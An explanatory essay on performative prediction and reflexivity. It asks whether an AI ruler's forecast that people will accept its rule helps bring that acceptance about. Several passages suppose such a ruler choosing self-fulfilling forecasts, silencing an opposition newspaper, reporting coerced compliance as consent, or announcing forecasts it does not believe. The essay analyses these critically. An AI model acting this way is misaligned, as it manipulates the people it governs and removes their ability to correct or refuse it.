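# When an AI ruler's forecast of consent helps to produce the consent

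## How can predicting consent change whether people consent?

A prediction about people can change what they do. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction that influences its own target a performative prediction. Social scientists use an older term, reflexivity, for the way society and beliefs about it influence each other. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that made the forecast wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

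The same difficulty arises when a ruler predicts whether people will accept it. Suppose an artificial intelligence governs a country, or is about to, and predicts that most people there will accept its authority. It may announce the prediction, act on it without announcing it, for instance by leaving a province without troops because it expects no trouble there, or do both. If most people then accept its authority, the prediction was accurate, but the AI may have helped make it so. The accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that people wanted this ruler beforehand. No such ruler exists, but researchers have studied these effects in banks, hospitals, epidemics and elections.

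### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The classic account is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton named the effect. Merton gives the example of an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent and has much of its money readily available. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors. Some queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue frightens others into joining, until the withdrawals caused by the rumour make the bank insolvent. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

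Merton also noted that the people who spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof that they were right all along, and so what he called a "reign of error" continues. A ruler that predicted acceptance and then got it could likewise claim that it had been right all along.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as false at the outset, which fits the case of a solvent bank better than some others. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, discusses police who attack an unruly crowd and provoke it to fight back. There may be no good answer to whether the crowd was peaceful before the police charged. Biggs instead asks whether it would have dispersed without violence if the police had held back. If so, the police's belief about the crowd helped to create the violence, whatever the crowd was like at the start. Opinion about an AI ruler is probably closer to the crowd than to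 the bank. Most people have never had to decide whether they would accept an AI ruler, so they may have no settled view for a first forecast to get wrong. We can still ask whether a different forecast would have led them to a different answer.

Biggs adds a further condition, that at least some of those involved misread the order of events and think the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect one another to, but they know this, so Biggs does not count the rule of the road as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A population could likewise go along with an AI ruler because everyone expects everyone else to, without anyone being mistaken about why. It makes sense to include that case, so a self-fulfilling forecast here means one that comes true at least partly because somebody made it or acted on it.

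A self-defeating forecast fails at least partly for the same reason. Merton called it the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is an example, though a messier one than the bank. In September 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, estimated how the epidemic would grow without further intervention or changes in community behaviour. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the estimate gave about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The projection for Liberia alone was about 226,000 cases by 27 December. The reported count on that date was 8,012, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, credit the forecast with part of the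 difference, writing that its worst-case scenarios made the urgency clear and helped to stimulate a massive global response.

Both of them worked at the CDC, so the agency was judging its own forecast, and there are reasons to discount that judgement a little. Sierra Leone got the same publicity but had 9,409 reported cases, more than its initial estimate of about 7,600. In Liberia, the original projection was about 23,000 cases by 31 October, and 6,525 were reported. In the agency's later modelling, isolating patients accounts for only part of this shortfall. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, refitted the model and then removed the effect of isolation from 23 September onwards. This added about 9,100 cases to the refitted model's estimate of about 6,200 for the actual epidemic, and the total of roughly 15,300 is still well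 short of 23,000. Earlier changes in behaviour may account for the rest, or the first projection may have been too high.

The CDC forecast what would happen *without* further action, so further action does not refute that forecast. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) make this point about a Covid-19 model in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, and they decline to call such a projection self-defeating in the strict sense. The forecast "Most people will accept my rule" has no such condition, so it would be wrong if announcing it provoked a revolt.

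Elections are closer to the AI's situation. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) suggests that predicting an almost certain win for one candidate might keep that candidate's voters at home and make the result closer. An AI that announced overwhelming support could similarly make its supporters complacent, or stir up opponents who had not been paying attention.

A forecast can matter without coming true in its details. *Scoring Rules* includes a very simple model of a self-fulfilling pull, in which the outcome is a weighted average of the forecast and of what would have happened anyway:

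outcome = α × forecast + (1 − α) × baseline

The original model deals in probabilities, but shares of a population serve just as well. The baseline is then the share of people who would accept if nobody made or acted on a forecast, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. Say the baseline is 40%, α is 0.3, and the AI announces that 80% will accept. The result is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40, or 52%. The figure of 80% was badly off. But the looser claim, that most people would accept, has come true, and without the announcement it would have been false. (An announced figure can also match its own outcome exactly, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the figure.)

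### Announcing the forecast and acting on it

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts in two ways. People may learn of the forecast and respond to it, as the depositors did, or the forecaster may act on it, which can affect the outcome even if no one else has heard the forecast.

Lending is the standard example of the second route. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model gives an applicant a high risk of default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. This can happen even if the applicant never sees the score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey that traces the example to the founding paper of the field, says the bank could in principle correct for this by predicting default separately at each interest rate. The survey considers it harder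 to correct for another effect, in which customers who know that a model exists may change their payment patterns to suit it. The routes can therefore mix, since people can adjust to a forecaster without seeing its forecast.

Acting on a forecast can make it come true or make it fail, and Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient has a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If it predicts that a discharged patient has a high chance of coming back, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well. An AI ruler's forecasts could also come true or fail because of how it acts on them. A forecast of resistance in one region might fail because the ruler cuts taxes there. A forecast of acceptance in another might fail because the ruler skips the consultation it would otherwise have held,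 which causes resentment.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change the course of events, from private ones, which they said have no causal power. That is true of a forecast an economist keeps in a drawer, but a bank's secret credit score affects borrowers because the bank acts on it. The same would be true of a government's secret forecasts. An AI ruler that promised never to publish its forecasts of consent could still change whether people consent by acting on them.

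Merton described both routes, though he did not separate them. His main interest was racial discrimination, and his example of it involves powerful people acting on their beliefs about people without power. White trade unionists believed Black workers were strikebreakers by nature and kept them out of the unions. Thousands of Black workers were unemployed after the First World War and could not afford to refuse jobs from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists then saw the strikebreaking they had expected. As evidence that exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. The unionists are a better model for an AI ruler than the depositors are, because the unionists controlled the conditions under which Black workers had to choose.

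In real cases the two routes are hard to separate. Van Basshuysen and colleagues studied the Covid-19 model from Imperial College London, which projected demand for critical care far above what British hospitals could supply. The government changed its strategy on 16 March 2020, immediately after the report came out, and the report's influence on policy is well documented. The projections may also have persuaded people directly to see less of each other, but van Basshuysen and colleagues call this more speculative. In Britain, at least, the modellers and the ministers were different people, and the ministers could refuse the advice, as they did that autumn when scientists called for a short second lockdown. If an AI both forecasts and governs, there is no separate decision-maker to refuse its advice.

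### Compliance, acceptance and consent

The prediction "most people will accept" is also vague, because it could refer to compliance, acceptance or consent. Compliance means doing what a ruler requires, for whatever reason. Acceptance means regarding the ruler's authority as justified or welcome. Consent is an informed and voluntary act or stance by which a person gives someone else authority over them. People can comply with a ruler they despise or welcome a ruler without having been asked for their consent.

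Suppose the AI announces that 95% of adults will consent to its government by registering with it within a month, and forbids employers to pay anyone who has not registered. By the end of the month 96% have registered, so the forecast is very accurate as a forecast of compliance. A confidential survey then finds that 40% of adults think the AI's authority justified or welcome, so as a forecast of acceptance it is 55 percentage points too high. It is also wrong as a forecast of consent, because people who would lose their wages by refusing have not agreed voluntarily. Some of the 40% may fully consent, if they understand what they are agreeing to and would agree even if refusing carried no penalty, but they can't be identified from the register. Compliance is the easiest of the three to count, so a government may be tempted to report it as acceptance or consent.

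The forecasts discussed here concern what people will in fact accept, given the information they have and the pressures they face. An announcement or a policy can raise or lower that acceptance. Political philosophers often ask instead what people *would* accept under better conditions. John Rawls's test of legitimacy, for example, is whether all reasonable citizens could endorse the constitution under which a government exercises its power, and counting how many people accept it cannot settle that.

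Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers possible future rule by a superintelligence and draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule. Good results would show that the AI is useful, but not that it has a right to govern. Consent is one possible source of such a right. Rost also covers fiduciary theories, on which a government must act in people's interest but they need not have chosen it. Even those theories require that people can revoke the arrangement, which gets harder as the gap in ability widens. An AI might instead appeal to its popularity, but that appeal is open to Bernard Williams's objection that acceptance does not count in a power's favour if the power itself produced it.

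### How close present systems come

Language models already predict citizens' political preferences on a small scale. Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, uses data from 267 Brazilian volunteers who chose between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. Six language models, after further training on data from half of the volunteers, predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six did better on liberals than on conservatives and centrists, and better on people with a college education. The models also helped to estimate the whole group's opinion from a small sample. The choices of 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in the proposals' overall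 popularity, and adding a model's predictions raised that to about 75%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems could do. The work is meant to help citizens take part in more decisions, and no system yet appears to rule people on the basis of such predictions. The volunteers made their choices before anyone trained a model to predict them, so the predictions could not affect those choices. Predictions could affect people's choices if a government showed them to people before they voted, or made policy from them.

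## Can an announced forecast of acceptance still be correct?

Morgenstern thought an announced forecast could not be correct, at least if it had enough authority for people to heed it. A forecaster who expects a reaction can adjust the figure for it, but people will then react to the new figure, so the forecaster has to change it again, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) say in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress led to the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

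In the standard example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a low price, farmers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, and the glut never happens. If the economist foresees this and forecasts a shortage instead, the farmers plant more wheat and the shortage doesn't happen either.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that some forecast in between may be right. There is a certain price at which farmers who believe the forecast will plant just enough wheat to bring that price about. An economist who announces that price will be correct, even though every farmer has reacted to the announcement. That same year, the American social scientist Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could predict the outcome if nobody heard the forecast. They asked whether publishing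 the forecast created a further difficulty, and concluded that it normally does not.

### Simon's argument

For an AI ruler, the argument starts from a response curve g, where g(p) is the share of people who accept when the AI announces a forecast of p. The forecast is correct if g(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of g. On a graph of acceptance against the forecast, the curve meets the diagonal at each correct forecast.

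If the AI announces that 0% will accept, actual acceptance can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If it announces 100%, actual acceptance can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A continuous curve, meaning one without jumps, must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. In symbols, g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

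Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani all relied on a more general result, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It also covers several forecasts at once, such as when an AI forecasts acceptance in fifty provinces and news from each affects acceptance in the others.

In the weighted average from the previous section, with a baseline of 40% and a pull of 0.3, a forecast of 80% led to 52% acceptance. If the AI corrects its forecast to 52% before announcing anything, it finds that 43.6% would accept, and if it corrects again to 43.6%, it gets about 41%. The corrections converge on 40%, the only correct forecast in this model, so Morgenstern's regress does not prevent a correct forecast here.

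The philosopher Roger Buck thought this kind of convergence made correct public forecasts possible. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. They proved that a correct forecast exists, and it can exist even when repeated corrections lead away from it.

### One city, three response curves

In a hypothetical city, 30% of adults accept the AI's authority whatever it forecasts, 30% never accept it, and 40% decide after hearing the forecast. The table gives total acceptance for three ways the last group might react.

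| Announced forecast | The 40% accept only if the forecast is at least 50% | The 40% accept only if the forecast is below 50% | The 40% turn away gradually as the forecast rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

If the 40% follow the crowd, a forecast of 30% acceptance and a forecast of 70% would each be correct once announced. An AI that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, yet its choice would determine whether a majority accepts the AI's rule. Anyone who later compared the forecast with the result would find that they matched in either case.

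In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) uses "trackers" to mean people who do what they expect others to do. In the model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster doesn't have to understand trackers very well, as long as they believe its forecast.

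The reaction could also be reversed, with the 40% accepting only if the forecast is below 50%. People might behave like this if they would tolerate the AI as long as enough others were resisting to keep it in check. (Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits".) Acceptance is then 70% after any forecast below 50% and 30% after any other forecast. No single forecast is correct, and the closest, 50%, is 20 points too high.

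Looser wording doesn't help much. Announcing that most people will accept leads to 30% acceptance, and announcing that most will refuse leads to 70%, so both forecasts are false. The AI could say "between 30% and 70%", which would be true but would leave open whether it had a majority. It could also choose its announcement at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average, even when a tiny change in the forecast makes the outcome jump.

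In the last column, the 40% still react contrarily, but at different figures. Some stop accepting when the forecast passes 41%, others when it passes 50% or 59%. Acceptance therefore falls steadily, by two points for each extra point in the forecast, from 70% at a forecast of 40% to 30% at a forecast of 60%. At a forecast of 50%, half of the 40% accept, total acceptance is 50%, and the forecast is correct. Each person still switches abruptly, but the curve is smooth because they switch at different figures.

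Repeated corrections fail in this case. An AI that first forecasts 49% finds that 52% would accept. Correcting the forecast to 52% gives 46%, then 58%, then 34%, and after that the figures alternate between 70% and 30% forever. But an AI that knows the curve can solve 70 − 2(p − 40) = p, with p in percentage points, and get 50.

### The philosophers' debate

Buck agreed with the economists that reactions to forecasts pose no special problem for prediction. His 1963 paper asked which predictions count as reflexive in the first place, and Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out his four conditions:

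- The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publication status had been different.
- That status was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that affected the outcome.
- People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
- Something about its publication, or the effects of publication, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

A forecast could meet the last condition even if the AI foresaw the effect of announcing it. Buck required only that the effect surprise someone involved, and it could surprise the people who later learned of it.

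In 1973 George Romanos proposed a broader definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps to make it true or false. Harel objects that this includes cases where nobody reacts to the prediction at all. For example, a scholar might predict how many articles certain journals will publish, then publish the prediction in one of them, adding the one article that makes the count correct. The objection is a good one if the subject is how people respond to forecasts, as it is when an AI announces that people will accept it.

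In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) objects that Romanos's account leaves out most real cases because it requires the announcement to be enough to determine the outcome. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith will lose only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine and has a better than 99.9% chance of winning.

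The announcement has almost reversed the odds, but it hasn't made Jones's victory certain. Kopec therefore calls a prediction "weakly reflexive" if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. This definition suits forecasts of acceptance, since an AI's forecast could make majority support much more likely without guaranteeing it. Kopec also accepts that people can express a prediction through an institution. For example, a school that puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers has in effect told anyone who knows the group's purpose that it expects the pupil to do poorly.

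More importantly, Kopec argues that if announcing a prediction makes it certain to come true, its success is no evidence of whether the theory behind it was right. If the announcement influences the outcome without guaranteeing it, whether success is evidence depends on the case. Kopec shows this with three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win.

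If the analyst keeps quiet, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if the theory is true and a 1/4 chance if it is false, so a win for X favours the theory by 3 to 1. If the analyst instead announces the prediction and this makes B vote for X, X is certain to win if the theory is true and has a 1/2 chance if it is false. A win then favours the theory by only 2 to 1. In other versions of the example, the announcement raises the ratio to 4 to 1 or lowers it to 3 to 4, in which case a win for X counts slightly against the theory that predicted it. Announcing a forecast can therefore strengthen or weaken the evidence from its success, depending on which voters the announcement influences.

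Philosophers also disagreed about whether only the social sciences have this problem. In 1956 Adolf Grünbaum described a computer that predicts a missile will miss and sends it new instructions, so that it hits. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders and has no beliefs to act on. Since the two had started from different definitions, Buck concluded that they were "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other".

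Harel distinguishes which science makes a prediction from who reacts to it. Zoologists once expected the snow leopard to die out soon, governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off its list of endangered species. So natural sciences, like social sciences, can make predictions that people react to. Harel thinks humans are the only known agents who react to beliefs in the relevant way, though other agents, including advanced AI systems, could in principle do so.

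### Where the assumptions fail

Simon's conclusion follows from his assumptions, so his critics have challenged the assumptions, most often continuity. Harel takes up an objection from the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert that the response curve can't be continuous, because shares of a finite population change in steps. In a town of ten voters, for example, a candidate can get 40% or 50% of the vote but not 45%.

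The objection is correct, but it matters little in a large population. If no two people change their minds at the same announced figure, the best forecast is never wrong by more than one person. An error of one person is 10 percentage points in the town but a ten-thousandth of a point in a city of a million.

Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, argue that Simon misapplied Brouwer's theorem. According to Harel, one of their arguments is that voters hear 42.8752% as 43%, so the curve moves in steps however large the population is. Here too the resulting error is usually small. If the correct forecast in the gradual version of the city were 50.4% and people heard it as 50%, acceptance would be 51.2%.

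Large jumps are more serious. The sociologist Richard Henshel pointed to shops that charge $39.99 because many customers resist paying $40, which suggests that demand drops suddenly at the round number. For acceptance of a ruler, the obvious round number is 50%, because above it most people accept the ruler. The abrupt versions of the city may therefore be more realistic than they look.

Only downward jumps can rule out a correct forecast, though. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it can avoid the diagonal only by dropping across it. If a higher forecast never lowers acceptance, there is always a correct forecast, even when the curve jumps, as it did at 50% in the crowd-following city. An AI whose subjects tend to follow the majority can therefore always find a forecast that comes true, and it may be able to choose between several.

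The argument also assumes that people believe the forecast. Suppose the AI announces 70% in the crowd-following city, but only half of the 40% believe it. The other half expect most people to refuse, so they refuse too. Acceptance is 50%, and the AI is wrong by 20 points, though a forecast of 50% would have been correct. If fewer than half of the 40% believe the AI, acceptance cannot reach 50%, and the only correct forecast is 30%. This agrees with Palacio-Vera, who finds that where nearly everyone is a tracker, the obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's lack of credibility.

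If a second forecaster disagrees with the AI, both can be wrong. Suppose the AI announces 70% and an opposition newspaper announces 30%. Either forecast would be correct if all of the 40% whose decision depends on the forecast believed it. If they split evenly, 50% accept and both forecasts are wrong by 20 points. The AI could make its forecast correct by discrediting the newspaper or shutting it down, so a ruler's accuracy may partly reflect its control over what people hear.

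Some people may also want to prove the AI wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded in 1954 that correct public prediction is then impossible. They compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player must show their coin first, but they doubted that this mattered much in practice. Harel disagrees, because people can gain by discrediting a forecaster. Wheat growers who want a higher official price might deliberately grow less than the government's economist predicted. Harel suggests that some of the shortages that follow price caps arise this way, but admits this would be hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing.

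An AI ruler's opponents would have a motive to falsify its forecasts, but their power to do so would depend on their numbers. Suppose that 60% of a city accept the AI regardless of the forecast, 5% coordinate to falsify it, and everyone else refuses. If the AI forecasts 65%, the group refuses and the figure is 60%. If it forecasts 60%, the group has to accept, or pretend to, which makes the figure 65%. The group can always falsify an exact forecast, but it can't falsify a forecast that most people will accept, because 60% accept whatever the group does.

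The assumption that the forecaster knows the response curve is the hardest to meet. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every relation in their model of the market, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct figure might exist without the forecaster ever finding it, or it might not exist at all. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

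Harel adds that people sometimes respond in ways nobody could have foreseen. An engineer who is told that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and that no existing technology can stop it, might invent one that can. A forecast of 70% acceptance might likewise prompt someone to invent a new form of protest. Harel concludes that a correct forecast is never possible in such cases. That seems too strong, because a forecaster that can't work out the right figure could still guess it by luck.

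An AI about to rule for the first time would know very little about its curve, because nobody has yet reacted to such a forecast. One announcement shows only how many people accept when that figure is announced. To learn the rest of the curve, the AI would have to announce other figures, and by then the earlier announcements may have changed how people react.

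## What happens when the AI keeps learning from reactions to its own forecasts?

An AI that doesn't know its response curve could still learn from experience. It could make a forecast, count how many people accept, retrain on the new data, and repeat. Companies often retrain models this way when predictions get worse. Sometimes the model itself has caused the decline, though companies tend to attribute it to outside changes. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) asked where retraining leads when the model is the cause.

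### Stable models and optimal models

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani considered forecasters who announce a figure for a whole election or market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a machine-learning model makes predictions for many individuals at once, using data about each. An AI ruler's model might take a person's age, district and tax record and output the probability that the person accepts the ruler's authority. The letter θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

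The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that result when the forecaster uses the model θ, including who accepts. It does the same job as the response curve, but for all the data about a population instead of a single share. A loss function then scores each prediction. With squared error, a prediction of 70% costs (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the person accepts, and 0.7², or 0.49, if the person refuses. If Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of the model θ on the data D, the main ideas of the framework are these:

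- The performative risk of a model is PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that its own use produces.
- Retraining replaces the current model θₜ with θₜ₊₁, the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)). This is the best model for the data that the last model produced.
- A model θₛ is performatively stable if θ = θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)). No other model does better on the data that θₛ produces, so retraining just returns θₛ again.
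- A model θₒ is performatively optimal if θ = θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)). It has the lowest performative risk of all the models the forecaster could use.

An AI that retrains takes people's behaviour as given and looks for the model that fits it best. To find the optimum, it would have to work out how people would behave under every other model too.

### Two answers for one district

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic can describe a district where

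forecast = 1/2 + θ

acceptance = 1/2 + μ + εθ

The district's initial leaning towards the AI is μ (mu), and the strength of the forecast's pull is ε (epsilon). Suppose μ is 0.05 and ε is 0.4. If the AI forecasts 50%, θ is 0, so the forecast has no pull and 55% accept. Each percentage point the AI forecasts above 50% adds 0.4 percentage points to that baseline.

Suppose the AI starts with a forecast of 50%. It sees that 55% accept, retrains, and forecasts 55%. Now 57% accept, so it forecasts 57% and gets 57.8%, and so on. Each new forecast equals the last acceptance, so θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. The forecasts stop changing when θ = μ + εθ, which gives

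θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.083

The AI then forecasts 58.3%, and 58.3% accept. This is the stable forecast, and the only correct one.

It is also 3.3 points above the baseline. In the weighted average from the first section, repeated corrections led back to the baseline because forecasting the baseline had no effect. In this district, only a forecast of 50% has no effect, and a forecast of 55% raises acceptance slightly. Retraining can therefore raise acceptance even if the AI is only trying to keep its forecasts up to date.

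The stable forecast is correct, but it doesn't have the lowest squared error. If the AI gives everyone in the district the same probability q, and a share a of them accept, the average squared error is

a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = (a − q)² + a(1 − a)

The term (a − q)² is the penalty for getting the share wrong. The term a(1 − a) remains even when the share is exactly right, because the AI can't tell which individuals will accept. It is largest when the district is evenly split and falls to zero when everyone does the same thing. Putting in the district's formulas gives

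PR(θ) = [μ − (1 − ε)θ]² + 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The slope of this curve is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ. Setting it to zero gives the lowest point:

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25

So the best-scoring forecast is 75%, and it leads to 65% acceptance.

| Forecast | Acceptance | Penalty for the wrong share | Remaining uncertainty | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.2500 |
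| 58.3% | 58.3% | 0 | 0.2431 | 0.2431 |
| 65% | 61% | 0.0016 | 0.2379 | 0.2395 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 90% | 71% | 0.0361 | 0.2059 | 0.2420 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.2500 |

A forecast of 75% is 10 points too high, which adds 0.0100 to the AI's penalty. But it also makes the district less evenly split, which reduces the penalty from remaining uncertainty by 0.0156 compared with the stable forecast. The total penalty is therefore lower than for the stable forecast, even though the stable forecast is correct. Even a forecast of 90%, which is 19 points too high, scores slightly better than the stable one.

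The gain is small, since a forecast of 75% has only about 2% less error than one of 58.3%. The next section considers whether a real system would pursue it. The size of the overstatement depends heavily on the pull. With a pull of 0.1, the stable forecast is 55.6% and the best-scoring one is 56.3%, a difference that hardly matters. As the pull approaches 0.45, the best-scoring forecast approaches 100%, although only about 77.5% accept.

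The overstatement also depends on scoring the AI's forecast for each person separately. If the score depended only on the gap between its forecast and the district's overall share, the correct forecast would have no error, so no other forecast could score better. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a traffic example in which the stable model is also optimal. When the model predicts a quick trip, more people take the route and slow it down. The travel time depends only on the weather and the prediction, so a stable model predicts it exactly and leaves no uncertainty to reduce.

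The coin example also covers a district that leans the other way, with a baseline of 45%. The forecast there is 1/2 − θ and acceptance is 1/2 − μ − εθ, so the figures mirror the first district's around 50%. Retraining leads to a forecast of 41.7%. The best-scoring forecast is 25%, which reduces acceptance to 35%. Rewarding accuracy favours forecasts that make the outcome more certain, which in this district means fewer people accepting the AI. If the two districts have equal populations, overall acceptance stays at 50% under the best-scoring forecasts, but the gap between the districts grows from 10 points to 30.

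### When retraining settles down

In the district, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable forecast to 40% of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result, which relies on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the least shifting it takes to turn one set of data into another.
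- The strong convexity, γ (gamma), is the least by which the loss curves upwards as the model's parameters change. A loss shaped like a steep bowl has one clearly best model.
- The joint smoothness, β (beta), limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. The condition requires people to react weakly enough that a change in the model leads to a smaller change at the next retraining.

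For the district, γ and β are equal, so the pull has to be less than 1. In the previous section's gradual version of the city, the reaction was twice this limit, and repeated corrections never settled.

The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. One example from Perdomo and colleagues resembles the earlier city, where 40% of people accept only if the forecast is below 50%, but in this example everyone reacts that way. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0%. An optimal forecast still exists, at 50%, but it is wrong by 50 points.

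Retraining can also fail when people hardly react. If the loss is a straight line rather than a bowl-shaped curve, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and a slight change in the data can move it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates between the two ends forever, however weakly people react.

They also simulated a bank, starting from 18,357 real credit records. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a lower risk score from the bank's latest model. With repeated retraining, the model stopped changing within a few rounds if applicants could adjust only a little, but it never stabilized if they could adjust a lot. But the adjustments didn't affect whether applicants defaulted, so the simulation is weak evidence about forecasts that change people's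 minds.

### When the stable model is a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the 55% district, this allows a gap of up to 40 percentage points between the two forecasts, but the actual gap is about 17.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the limit is often too loose to be useful, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In its example, the data are a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The first term lowers the loss when θ and z have the same sign, and the second raises it as θ moves away from 0. If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ settles at 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Any other model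 would do better because the data would follow it, but retraining doesn't account for this because it treats the data as fixed.

This happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which the convergence theorem guarantees that retraining will reach the stable model. The loss in the example is artificial, though, and doesn't measure forecasting error. Two other examples in the paper use squared error, so they are closer to an AI rewarded for accuracy.

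One example is a self-fulfilling prophecy in which every model is stable, meaning that retraining gives the AI no reason to change its forecast. Suppose an AI ruler forecasts how many people will volunteer for its civil guard. The number who come forward equals the forecast on average, but it typically varies around that average by as much as the forecast itself. An AI optimized only for accuracy would do best to predict that it had no support, because if it forecast zero volunteers, nobody would come forward and the forecast would be exactly right.

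In the other example, the forecast affects only how variable the outcome is. Suppose that an average of 60,000 people attend the AI's inauguration whatever it forecasts, and that the spread around that average is half the forecast. The stable forecast is 60,000, with a spread of 30,000. The optimal forecast is 48,000. It is 12,000 too low on average, but it cuts the spread to 24,000 and the average squared error by a fifth. So a forecaster can gain from bias even when it doesn't change what people do on average.

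Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people are reassured by hearing their own ideas repeated. To get out, the forecaster has to learn how the data change in response to its models. They propose that it first try out randomly chosen models and record what happens, then use those records to estimate the reactions and calculate the best model. In a version of the bank simulation, this took a few thousand observations. A cruder method, which estimated the slope of the error by trial and error, hadn't fully converged after a million.

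For an AI ruler, the first stage would mean announcing forecasts it didn't believe, to see how people responded. Retraining needs no such experiments. It is also easier for an outsider to check whether a model is stable than whether it is optimal, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, because stability depends only on the data the model itself produces. Proving that a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data each would produce.

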